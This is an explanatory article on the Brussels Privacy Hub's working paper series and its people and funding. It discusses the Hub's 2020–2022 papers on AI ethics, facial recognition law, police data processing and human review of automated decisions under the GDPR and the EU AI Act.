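# The Brussels Privacy Hub Working Papers and their work on AI regulation

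## The Hub and its working paper series since 2014

The Brussels Privacy Hub is a research centre for privacy and data protection law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Two law professors, Paul De Hert and Christopher Kuner, founded it in 2014. The Hub trains lawyers, holds conferences and publishes a series of working papers, which are drafts released for comment, often before a journal version. A few papers from 2020 to 2022 deal with artificial intelligence, covering ethics guidelines, facial recognition, police use of large data sets, and the role people should play in automated decisions. The European Union was preparing its AI Act in those years, and the Hub aimed to be "a source of expertise for EU policymakers".

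### People and money

De Hert and Kuner ran the Hub together for seven years. De Hert holds a chair in criminal law at VUB. Kuner, who specialises in international data protection, also worked as Senior Privacy Counsel in the Brussels office of the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati and sat on the European Commission's stakeholder group on data protection law. Several other people the Hub listed as members around 2022 also had experience outside academia. Hielke Hijmans chaired the litigation chamber of the Belgian Data Protection Authority, and Juraj Sajfert, who later co-wrote one of the AI-related papers, had spent more than five years in the Commission's data protection unit.

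In September 2021 the Brussels Privacy Hub announced that De Hert, who had just become a vice-dean, would step back as director. Gianclaudio Malgieri took over in October. Malgieri had a VUB doctorate, taught at the EDHEC business school in France and had worked with the Hub since 2016. De Hert stayed on as a member and kept writing for the series. Kuner was already talking of retirement in the September announcement. He left in 2023 according to The Org's *Christopher Kuner*, though this profile on a website of organisation charts is weak evidence for the exact year.

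Neither founder runs the Hub today. The programme of the *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2026* lists Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon and Barbara Lazarotto as co-directors and Malgieri as honorary director. The Hub holds this annual conference with the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. Stalla-Bourdillon is a professor of IT law at VUB. Lazarotto is a postdoctoral researcher there and also directs CPDP, a large yearly privacy conference in Brussels.

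Most of the Hub's members draw a full or part-time salary from VUB, where they belong to the Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) research group. According to an undated Brussels Privacy Hub page, the rest of the money comes from research projects, private donations and teaching, which has included a summer academy and a course for lawyers at Deloitte Amsterdam. On the same page, the Hub writes, "Historically the largest private donor has been, and remains, Google." The page still names De Hert as a director, so it probably dates from 2021 or earlier, and it is unclear whether Google is still the largest donor in 2026.

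Google's funding matters because the Hub studies the regulation of companies like Google. The Hub accepted donations only as unrestricted gifts and refused grants that would limit its research or attach conditions to it. VUB's legal department checked and signed the agreements with funders. These rules are sensible, but the Hub gave no amounts, so it is hard to tell how much it would have lost if Google had stopped funding it. Corporate money also pays for part of the symposium. The 2026 sponsors were Microsoft, the technology investor Prosus and the Consumer Empowerment Project, a joint venture of Google and the consumer group Euroconsumers.

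### How the series works

The Brussels Privacy Hub's *Working Papers* are meant to circulate "research in progress for comment and discussion", according to the series' archived page. The series accepts papers on any subject in privacy or data protection, including international data flows, policing and new technologies.

Under the Brussels Privacy Hub's one-page *Working Paper Guidelines*, authors submit a title, an abstract of 100 to 150 words, key words and a text of 15 to 20 single-spaced pages in Garamond, using whatever citation style is standard in their field. They may also include recommendations. The Hub does not seem to have enforced the page limit. Of the eleven papers from 2020 to 2022 for which it gives lengths, only two fall within the limit; the shortest has 9 pages and the longest 46.

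Each paper has a volume number, which changes with the year, and a running number, which continues across volumes. A paper from January 2020, for instance, is volume 6, N°17. The series' ISSN, the identifier libraries use for periodicals, is 2565-9979.

The Hub describes no peer review in its guidelines or on the page that lists the papers. It names an editorial board of De Hert, Kuner and, in one version of the guidelines, their VUB colleague Serge Gutwirth. One paper credits a Hub member as its editor, so some editing took place. But the Hub mentions no outside referees or criteria for acceptance, so a paper in the series is best treated as a draft that the editors were willing to publish. This is normal for working papers, but it means that publication in the series adds little to an argument's authority, and that a later journal version, where one exists, is the better text to cite.

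### Who wrote what

The archived list runs from N°19 (February 2020) to N°32 (January 2022). It has twelve papers because it omits N°24 and N°25, which the Brussels Privacy Hub announced in its news items in the summer of 2020. The output of these two years, including those two papers, is shown below.

| No. | Date | Authors | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Feb 2020 | Jasmontaite, De Hert | Access to the internet in the EU | 23 |
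| 20 | Mar 2020 | Gil González, De Hert, Papakonstantinou | The proposed ePrivacy Regulation | not given |
| 21 | Apr 2020 | De Hert, Malgieri | European case law on surveillance | 42 |
| 22 | May 2020 | Van Dijk, Casiraghi | Ethics and data protection law, with AI as the case | 23 |
| 23 | Jun 2020 | Hong | China's cybersecurity reviews | 9 |
| 24 | Jul 2020 | Johnston | Privacy law and digital harms | not given |
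| 25 | Aug 2020 | Botta | Universities' use of education technology during Covid-19 | not given |
| 26 | Sep 2020 | Aguinaldo, De Hert | European police and US data companies | 16 |
| 27 | Jun 2021 | De Hert, Bouchagiar | Facebook plugins and joint responsibility for data | 24 |
| 28 | Sep 2021 | De Hert, Bouchagiar | Anonymity of mobile phone users | 26 |
| 29 | Oct 2021 | De Hert, Bouchagiar | Facial recognition and biometric data in the US | 46 |
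| 30 | Nov 2021 | De Hert | Police powers and the rule of law in the pandemic | 33 |
| 31 | Dec 2021 | De Hert, Sajfert | Big data policing | 16 |
| 32 | Jan 2022 | Lazcoz, De Hert | People in the governance of automated systems | 31 |

De Hert wrote or co-wrote ten of the fourteen papers, including every one from September 2020 onwards. Malgieri co-wrote one, on surveillance, and Kuner wrote none. For its last year and a half on this list, the series was in effect an outlet for one of its editors and that editor's co-authors. This is a reason not to read the papers as the collective position of a research centre, though it isn't evidence of their quality either way.

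The first eighteen papers are harder to reconstruct. The Hub's news items identify three of them. N°12, from August 2018, is by De Hert and Irene Kamara and defends "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds on which a company may use personal data, against the charge that it is a loophole. N°13, from October 2018, is by Anbar Jayadi, an Indonesian visiting scholar, and covers the Cambridge Analytica scandal in Indonesia; a draft was available in July. In N°17, Monique Mann (also a visitor) and Tobias Matzner examine algorithmic profiling and the limits of data protection and anti-discrimination law in dealing with the new kinds of discrimination it can produce. None of the three is by Kuner, who put at least two papers of this period into a Cambridge law faculty series instead. It is still unclear who wrote the other fifteen, and Kuner may well have written some of them.

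The series continued after the Hub moved to a new website in May 2022. The Cyber & Data Security Lab's *2025 CDSL Year in Review* (2026), the annual report of another VUB group, lists two Hub working papers from 2025, both on EU data governance and both with Lazarotto, Stalla-Bourdillon and Pablo Trigo Kramcsák among the authors. One is a response to a Commission call for evidence, so working papers and policy submissions have become a little harder to tell apart. The lab cites the two papers as 12(1) and 12(2), which looks like a new numbering that restarts with each volume. It doesn't quite fit the old volume count, since one volume a year from volume 6 in 2020 would make 2025 volume 11. It is impossible to tell from the numbers how many papers came out between N°32 and these two.

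The first of the pair also went on to a journal. The research portal of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel records that *Computer Law & Security Review* accepted it in February 2026 as a peer-reviewed article. (Stalla-Bourdillon is the journal's editor-in-chief as well as a co-author.)

Four papers deal most directly with AI. N°22, by Niels van Dijk and Simone Casiraghi, is about "ethification", the spread of ethics guidelines, committees and experts into fields that law also regulates. N°29 covers American attempts to regulate facial recognition, and N°31 covers the limits that European data protection law sets on big data policing. N°32, by Guillermo Lazcoz and De Hert, is about the purpose of human involvement in automated decisions and who is accountable for it.

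### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, and almost anything done with it, from collection to deletion. Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A hospital that rents scheduling software is the controller of its patients' data. The software company is usually only a processor, which acts on the hospital's instructions and has fewer duties.

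A controller needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to process personal data. It must collect data for a specific purpose (purpose limitation) and take no more than that purpose requires (data minimisation). The accountability principle also requires it to be able to show that it complies, so a company that treats data well but keeps no record of how is still in breach. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and of the measures against them, before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. National data protection authorities enforce these rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

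Article 22 is the provision that matters most for AI. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a loan refusal made by a bank's software alone. A controller may take such decisions only where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. It is unclear whether a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee clicks "approve" on every output. Regulators have therefore asked for meaningful intervention by someone with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome.

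N°31 is about Directive 2016/680, which applies instead of the GDPR when police or prosecutors process data to investigate crime. The directive dates from the same year as the GDPR and has similar principles, but leaves more to national legislation.

The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, starts from the system and not from the data, and applies even where a system uses no personal data at all. Its model is EU product safety law. The heaviest duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, and lighter ones on the deployer, who uses it in the course of work. (The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user", and so do papers from that time.)

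The duties of providers and deployers depend on the system's risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems, which include many of those used to sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police evaluate evidence. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, look after the quality of its training data and, under Article 14, design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. For most other systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties or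 none. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter, which was not in the 2021 proposal.

The GDPR and the AI Act overlap, but they define roles differently. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act. The company that built the system is a provider under the AI Act, but it may have no role under the GDPR when the bank turns a customer down, even though it made most of the choices that shaped the decision.

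The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and national governments had a first compromise text by the end of that November. They settled their common position in December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor reported. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the governments in May, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were to start in stages, with the bans in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the rest from August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package that would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act, according to the campaign network EDRi (2026). Talks on the GDPR changes were continuing in October 2026.

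N°22 therefore came out eleven months before the AI Act was proposed. The other three appeared six to nine months after the proposal. N°32, the only one of the four with the Act in its title, was based on a draft that lawmakers kept revising for another two years.

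## Papers on AI ethics, facial recognition and police data, 2020 and 2021

In May 2020 the EU had no law on AI, but several of its institutions had published ethics guidelines for it. In *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020) found that, on privacy, these guidelines added very little to data protection law, which already covered any AI system that used personal data.

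### Ethics next to the law

Van Dijk and Casiraghi use "ethics" to mean the work of official committees, advisers and reviewers, as distinct from moral philosophy in universities. The EU began to organise ethics in this way in 1991, when the Commission set up an advisory group on biotechnology. Its successor, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, issued a statement on AI in 2018. By 2019, a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members included many from industry, had written *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for the Commission. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who supervises the EU institutions' own use of data, also had an ethics advisory group. AI4EU, an EU-funded project with 79 partners and a budget of €20 million, had something similar, called an "Ethics Observatory".

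They sort all this into three types. Research ethics consists of rules that can bind researchers. Applicants for EU research money go through an ethics review, the reviewers can write requirements into the grant agreement, and a researcher who ignores them can lose the payment. Innovation governance ethics consists of principles for steering a technology where the law is missing or unclear, such as the expert group's guidelines and Google's AI principles. These principles have no legal force. In business ethics, good conduct is a selling point, as when the Commission's in-house think tank wrote in 2018 that "Europe should emerge as a quality brand for AI".

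Van Dijk and Casiraghi borrow the idea of "boundary work" from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. Gieryn showed in 1983 how scientists gain money and independence by drawing lines between science and other activities, and how they move the lines when it suits them. Scientists stress that basic research is separate from its applications when they want to keep the government out of universities, but stress that it leads to applications when they want public funding. Van Dijk and Casiraghi think the EU's ethics experts treat the law in the same way. The experts say people need ethics because it goes beyond the law, but when they have to explain where their principles get their authority, they point to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR.

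The best evidence for this is "Ethics and data protection", a guidance note that a panel of experts wrote for research applicants in 2018. The note warns that legal research is not necessarily ethical, but most of its "higher ethics risks" (sensitive data, children, large-scale processing, profiling) are ones that data protection law already singles out. Its remedy is a data protection impact assessment, which is a legal tool, and it refers to the data protection regulators' guidelines for when to carry one out. Much of the privacy checklist in the expert group's guidelines also repeats the GDPR, with questions about consent, encryption and the data protection officer. Van Dijk and Casiraghi worry that a philosopher reviewing an impact assessment might miss legal mistakes, so that a project gets a weaker check than the GDPR is meant to ensure. They give no example of a project where this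 happened.

This argument is convincing on privacy but less so on the guidelines as a whole. Van Dijk and Casiraghi concede that the expert group's questions about the environment and the loss of job skills go beyond the law. It also isn't obvious that ethicists are wrong to borrow from legal texts. Dignity and equality were moral ideas long before the Charter, and an ethicist who cites it may only be choosing wording that every member state has accepted. The more practical problem is that a researcher reading such a document can't tell legal duties from advice.

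Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford and a member of the expert group, makes the most developed case for ethics alongside law. Floridi separates "hard" ethics, which shapes the law or opposes it (as in the struggle against apartheid), from "soft" ethics, which concerns what to do beyond what a good law requires. Soft ethics only makes sense where a good law such as the GDPR exists. Floridi compares compliance to playing by the rules and soft ethics to playing well enough to win.

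There are good reasons to support soft ethics. A company that complies with the GDPR still has to choose between several lawful products, some better for people than others, and the law doesn't settle that choice. Soft ethics also can't excuse a breach of the law, because it starts from compliance. It may also help when people avoid a useful technology out of fear or ignorance. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an overview of a discussion of Floridi's work, the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo supports soft ethics partly for this reason. Floridi also recognises that companies can abuse ethics. Van Dijk and Casiraghi take part of their list of abuses from him, including "ethics lobbying", the use of ethics to delay legislation.

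Floridi and the expert group also argue that law cannot keep up with technology. Van Dijk and Casiraghi answer that ethics can fall behind too, since the Data Protection Supervisor's advisers thought digital technology might force people to revisit ideas such as trust, friendship and autonomy. They add that ethics is quick because it skips parliaments and courts. It is often unclear who helped write a set of principles, who checks that a company follows them and who is responsible for violations.

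The point about speed is weaker than the one about legitimacy, because a committee can rewrite its guidelines in months, while the AI Act took more than three years. The point about legitimacy would hold even if ethics were much faster than law, and Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics doesn't really answer it.

*The ‘Ethification’ of ICT Governance* (van Dijk, Casiraghi and Gutwirth, 2021) is the journal version, published in *Computer Law & Security Review* with Serge Gutwirth as a third author. It widened the subject from data protection law to the governance of information technology in general. Its main addition is "convergence work". According to the abstract, ethics also serves as "normative glue" between groups with different interests. Van Dijk, Gutwirth and Casiraghi (2020) had already included a version of this idea in an abstract five months after the working paper.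 The addition improves the argument because the working paper mostly describes ethicists competing with lawyers, which doesn't explain why officials, companies and academics were all so willing to sign up to "trustworthy AI".

The AI Act then settled one of the paper's worries, that ethics would replace legislation. Events were closer to what Floridi and the expert group had expected, with guidelines first and then a law that drew on them. Human oversight, for instance, was one of seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines and is now Article 14 of the Act. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, calls this process the diffusion of "fuzzy ethics" into domestic law. Unelected experts therefore helped shape the law's starting point, which is roughly what van Dijk and Casiraghi meant when they wrote that ethics was taking up a "constitutional" position.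 But Parliament and the governments could then change the text, and did, so the objection about legitimacy is much weaker here.

Ethics kept a role after the AI Act became law. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct and refers to the EU's ethics guidelines as a source for them. Casiraghi (2024), in *The “Ethification” of Artificial Intelligence*, still found ethics becoming "institutionalized at different levels". Frahm and Schiølin (2023), in *Toward an ‘Ever Closer Union’*, give ethics a larger role, as a way for the EU to justify its authority to govern AI. If they are right, the rivalry between ethics and law matters less than N°22 suggests, because ethics helped to make the law possible.

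The 2019 guidelines did not set any "red lines", meaning uses of AI that are never acceptable. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained publicly that its chair had refused to include them. N°29 is largely about whether the law should set a red line for facial recognition.

### Facial recognition and the American example

De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021), in *Facial Recognition, Visual and Biometric Data in the US*, think that EU law is too general to control this technology. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of biometric data, such as a face scan or a fingerprint, to identify someone uniquely. It lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The GDPR does not settle whether a person does that by walking down the street or posting a photograph on Facebook. A system that reads something from a face without identifying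 anyone may fall entirely outside the rule. Directive 2016/680 allows the police to process biometric data where this is strictly necessary and the law authorises it. De Hert and Bouchagiar call the European approach a "no, but" and contrast it with the "big no" of some American laws.

They draw five lessons from the United States: laws should name the technology, be clear about their scope, set precise requirements, ban some uses outright and give people practical remedies. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, the first state law on biometrics, does each of these to some extent. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, and applies only to private entities. Before a company takes a fingerprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention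 policy and destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, even with consent.

BIPA is famous for letting anyone aggrieved by a violation sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for the actual loss if that is greater. Article 82 of the GDPR also lets people claim compensation, but they have to prove damage, and the damage from a stray face scan is hard to quantify. Facebook agreed to pay $550 million to settle a BIPA case over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs. (The sum later rose to $650 million, which a court approved in February 2021.) De Hert and Bouchagiar doubt that such sums mean much to a company of that size, or to users who might each receive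 about $300.

The American laws are weaker than N°29 suggests. De Hert and Bouchagiar praise the US approach to consent as more demanding than Europe's, and their main example is a federal bill under which consent must be free from "duress or undue influence". But the same bill, like BIPA, lets an employer make consent a condition of the job. The GDPR is stricter here. In a case the paper mentions, the Dutch data protection authority fined a company €750,000 for scanning its employees' fingerprints, partly because workers can't freely refuse their employer. The authority needed no special law on fingerprints to do this. De Hert and Bouchagiar also write that duties not to discriminate are "completely absent in the EU", although Article 11 of Directive 2016/680 prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

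The bans are also limited in reach and duration. BIPA does not apply to the police. The broadest prohibition in the paper, on biometric surveillance by federal agencies, was only a bill. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was due to expire in 2023, and Baltimore's ban at the end of 2022 unless the city renewed it. De Hert and Bouchagiar do acknowledge the advantages of general rules. Laws that name a technology are usually read narrowly, and the paper cites a 2021 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a law on automatic telephone dialling did not cover Facebook's login messages.

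BIPA has become weaker since 2021. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle*, a case about fingerprint scanners at a burger chain, that every scan was a separate violation. Even at the lower rate of $1,000 per violation, an employee who scanned a finger twice a day would be owed $500,000 after 250 working days. White Castle had warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. The state legislature changed the law in August 2024. Repeatedly collecting the same data from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

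On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court extended the limit to cases that were already pending when the amendment passed. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, the court reasoned that the amendment had changed the damages, not the standards of liability. A company with 10,000 employees could still owe between $10 million and $50 million, so the right to sue remains a serious threat. But the episode complicates the lesson about remedies, because De Hert and Bouchagiar feared that the penalties were too small for the largest companies, while Illinois found them too large for ordinary employers.

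### The bans in the AI Act

De Hert and Bouchagiar added a postscript on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, writing that its prohibitions "are not real prohibitions". The ban on facial recognition covered only "real-time" (live) identification by the police in public places, not searches of old footage. It had several exceptions, and the police could start using the technology without permission in an emergency. European companies could still sell it to repressive governments. The ban on manipulative AI covered only physical or psychological harm to an individual, not financial harm or harm to society.

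Most of this was accurate, but the account of high-risk systems was less accurate. The main text describes only safety components and products that need an outside assessment. It mentions the separate list in Annex III, which included biometric identification and much police software, only in a footnote.

Lawmakers changed Article 5 a good deal before they adopted it in 2024.

| Subject | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
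|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, except to find victims, stop imminent threats or find suspects | Banned, with much the same exceptions |
| Crimes that justify a live search for a suspect | 32 types, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Emergency use without permission | Police could ask during or after use, with no deadline | Police must ask within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if refused |
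| Identification from recorded footage | High-risk, not banned | High-risk; police usually need permission within 48 hours, and untargeted use is banned |
| Face databases from untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | No ban | Banned |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Use of biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | No ban | Banned, with an exception for some police uses |
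| Manipulative AI | Banned if it causes physical or psychological harm to a person | Banned if it causes significant harm to a person or group |
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for everyone |

The AI Act keeps the structure that De Hert and Bouchagiar disliked. Its rule on live facial recognition by the police is still a "no, but", a ban with exceptions. Article 5 bans the technology's use but not its sale, so exports can continue. A shop that scans its customers' faces is restricted more by the GDPR than by this ban. However, the exceptions are now narrower. Police need a national law before they can rely on them, and each country may set stricter rules or allow no exceptions at all. Several of the new bans, such as the one on scraping, are as specific as anything in the American laws. The complaint that the Act lacked real prohibitions was reasonable in 2021 but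 is now too strong.

### Police data under Directive 2016/680

Two months after N°29, De Hert wrote about the police again and was much more favourable to EU law. In N°29, the directive "appears police-friendly" and its terms are "permissive". In *The Fundamental Right to Personal Data Protection in Criminal Investigations and Proceedings* (N°31), De Hert and Sajfert (2021) defend it as a "delicate balance" between privacy and security. The two papers don't quite contradict each other, since N°29 is about biometric data and N°31 about general principles, but together they leave it unclear how satisfied De Hert was with the directive. Sajfert's years at the Commission may partly explain the change of tone.

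N°31, a draft chapter for a handbook on EU criminal law, is about "big data policing", in which software searches large data sets for patterns. Police may use it to predict where crimes will happen, for instance by monitoring social media, or who is likely to commit them, for instance by profiling airline passengers. This is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, because an analyst looking for unexpected patterns can't say in advance what the data are for, and with data minimisation, because nobody knows which data will turn out to be useful. The American law professor Paul Ohm concluded in 2014 that limits on purpose are not enough against a technique that "empowers through surprise". De Hert and Sajfert admit the difficulty but argue that the directive relaxes both principles without abandoning them.

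Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use data for a new purpose often has to test whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between the two, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. The police have a simpler rule under Article 4(2) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), which lets them reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. On these conditions, a force that obtained phone records in a burglary case could use them in a drugs case. If the data are used outside law enforcement, say by a tax office, the GDPR applies and a law must permit the new use.

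It is harder to say what should happen when a company, such as a taxi app, gives its passenger records to the police. The legal scholar Catherine Jasserand argued that the directive has a gap here, since nobody checks whether the police's purpose is compatible with the one for which the passengers gave their data. De Hert and Sajfert reply that no such check is needed, because the handover falls under the GDPR and the police's receipt of the records is a new collection under the directive, with its own purpose and legal basis. This reading is legally coherent, but it gives passengers none of the protection that Jasserand found missing. They have to rely on the national law that authorises the police, and De Hert and Sajfert concede that laws allowing data to leave the police are often unclear or imprecise.

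De Hert and Sajfert think that a difference in wording on data minimisation matters a lot. The GDPR says that data must be "limited to what is necessary", while the directive keeps an older wording, "not excessive". They argue that under the directive a police force doesn't have to prove that it needed every item. It can "grab and hold on to data in a rougher manner", as long as it doesn't collect data on everyone "just in case". Other commentators, such as Cécile de Terwangne, see little practical difference between the two wordings. De Hert and Sajfert never apply their reading to an actual predictive system, so it is difficult to know where rough collection ends and excessive collection begins. Their closest example is a reprimand that the Finnish police received in 2021 for using Clearview AI, a company that sells searches of a face database.

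The Court of Justice has since given the police less room than this reading suggests. In a Bulgarian case (C-205/21), it ruled in January 2023 that police may not systematically take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional crime without showing that this is strictly necessary. That ruling relied partly on the directive's stricter rule for sensitive data. *Landeck*, an Austrian case from October 2024 about access to a suspect's phone, dealt with the words "not excessive". The Court read them together with the Charter and required a law that defines the relevant offences, respect for proportionality and, except in urgent cases, prior approval by a court or independent body. The difference in wording between the directive and the GDPR therefore seems to matter less than De Hert and Sajfert thought.

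Others have been more pessimistic about the directive from the start. Lynskey (2019), in *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law*, called the protection from predictive policing "precarious", in part because it is uncertain whether data protection law covers these systems. A map of likely burglaries, for example, may contain no personal data. In its *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026), the campaign network EDRi finds that growing surveillance powers call into question the "robustness and adequacy" of the EU's rules.

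De Hert and Sajfert ended with a "gut feeling" that the EU would soon need more specific rules for this kind of policing, and urged it to put them in the AI Act. The EU did so in part. Article 5 now bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not normally cover predictions about places, such as which streets to patrol.

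## The 2022 paper on human oversight of automated decisions

EU law often accepts a machine's output on the condition that a person is involved. For example, the AI Act's ban on predicting crimes exempts software that only supports a human assessment. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (N°32), Lazcoz and De Hert (2022) conclude that human review exists mainly to keep an organisation responsible for its own decisions, and that the organisation should have to show that the review works.

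N°32 was a first draft for a special issue of *Computer Law & Security Review*, which published the final version in 2023. (Its last pages also list the whole series up to January 2022, including the early papers missing from the Hub's archived page. De Hert wrote or co-wrote 19 of the 32, and Kuner none.)

### A person before the decision or after it

Lazcoz and De Hert divide the decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR covers into two groups. In the first, a person takes part before the decision takes effect, so it is not "solely" automated and the article's prohibition doesn't apply. In the second, the decision is fully automated under one of the three exceptions (contract, law or consent), and safeguards such as review on request come afterwards. Where the exception is a national or EU law, the GDPR requires only "suitable measures", without listing them.

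The paper's two main examples come from the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. An authority that uses software to assess social benefit claims may refuse a claim only after an official has reviewed the refusal. A bank may let software refuse a credit card immediately, as long as the applicant can have a person review the refusal later. Unlike the benefit claimant, the credit card applicant has to know that a review is possible and ask for it.

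The regulators' demand for "meaningful" intervention applies to both kinds of review. It comes from guidelines last revised in 2018. The word is not in Article 22, and Lazcoz and De Hert would add it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Lazcoz and De Hert admit that this may be impossible, because the software may have compared the applicant with far more data than a person could go through.

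Courts and regulators had begun to apply this standard by 2022. The Amsterdam District Court used it in cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers. In some cases, even giving reviewers the power to overrule the software was not enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* cites a Portuguese university that monitored students' exams with software, and concludes that reviewers also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system.

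### Two reasons for human intervention

The drafting history of the GDPR explains little about Article 22, so Lazcoz and De Hert go back to its predecessor, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 1990 the Commission worried that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and deprive them of any influence over the result. In 1992 it added that officials might trust sophisticated software too much and abdicate their responsibilities.

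The first worry is about contestability. Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs a person to hear the challenge. Otherwise they face an authority that can't be reasoned with, like Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Review on request meets this need, but it depends on people complaining, and those with the most time, money and confidence are the most likely to do so. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has pointed out that it also corrects mistakes in only one direction, since nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received.

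The second worry is about accountability. The GDPR makes a controller responsible for the accuracy and fairness of its decisions, but a controller that lets software decide without checking it can't know whether those decisions are accurate and fair. Human review is then one way for the controller to keep control of its own processing. Lazcoz and De Hert favour this second reason because it applies to every significant decision, whether or not anyone complains. Under it, the controller must also show that its reviewers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate decisions.

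This is a good reason to do more than wait for complaints, but a weaker reason to treat contestability as secondary, because a person who has lost a benefit wants to find the mistake, while the controller may prefer not to.

### Impact assessments as proof

The proof should come from the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 22 covers "solely" automated decisions, but Article 35, which requires the DPIA, leaves out that word. It covers extensive evaluations of people "based on" automated processing that lead to significant decisions. A bank therefore can't avoid a DPIA by putting an employee between the software and the customer. The bank has to describe its safeguards in the DPIA, which Lazcoz and De Hert take to include who reviews the decisions, at what stage and with what effect. It can describe the reviewers' authority once, but has to keep checking their effect for as long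 as it uses the system.

Malgieri, the Hub's director when N°32 came out, had already published on related questions in *International Data Privacy Law*. In 2017 he and Giovanni Comandé, an Italian law professor, argued that the GDPR gives people a right to "legibility", meaning that they should be able to understand the data and logic behind an automated decision. They were answering Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of individual decisions. In 2021 Malgieri and the American law professor Margot Kaminski described the GDPR as a combination of individual rights and system-wide governance, with the DPIA as a link between the two. A company that has analysed its system properly for a DPIA also has the material to explain it to the public, affected groups and individuals. N°32 takes up this description but uses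 the DPIA to find out whether the reviewers are doing anything.

Lazcoz and De Hert insist that no one can detect automation bias from a single decision. To see why, suppose a bank's software produces 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and employees review them all before they take effect. The reviewers reverse 5 of the wrong refusals and let the other 95 stand, along with all the correct ones.

The reviewers upheld 995 refusals, and 900 of those were correct, so a careful reviewer would usually agree with the software. Any one of the 95 wrong refusals is little evidence of a careless review, since a careful reviewer can miss a difficult case. Individually, the five reversals suggest that the review works well. Only the totals show the problem, which is that the reviewers caught 5% of the mistakes and left 95 people wrongly refused.

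The bank could not tell this from the 0.5% reversal rate. The rate would be the same if the software had made only 5 mistakes and the reviewers had caught them all. The bank therefore needs a separate estimate of the software's error rate. It could have a second team thoroughly investigate a random sample of the refusals without seeing the software's recommendations. In a sample of 200 there would be about 20 mistakes, and the original reviewers would have caught about one of them.

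A low catch rate is only a sign of automation bias, because the reviewers might instead be short of time or information. To find out, the bank could give some reviewers the same files without the recommendation and see whether they find more mistakes.

N°32 does not explain how a controller should estimate its error rate, which is often the hardest part. A benefits office can check a refusal against the legal conditions for the benefit, but a bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid the loan.

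If the assessment shows that human review is meaningless, Lazcoz and De Hert think the controller should first try another way of dividing the work between people and software. If nothing helps, the decisions count as solely automated and are unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

### Who checks the reviewers

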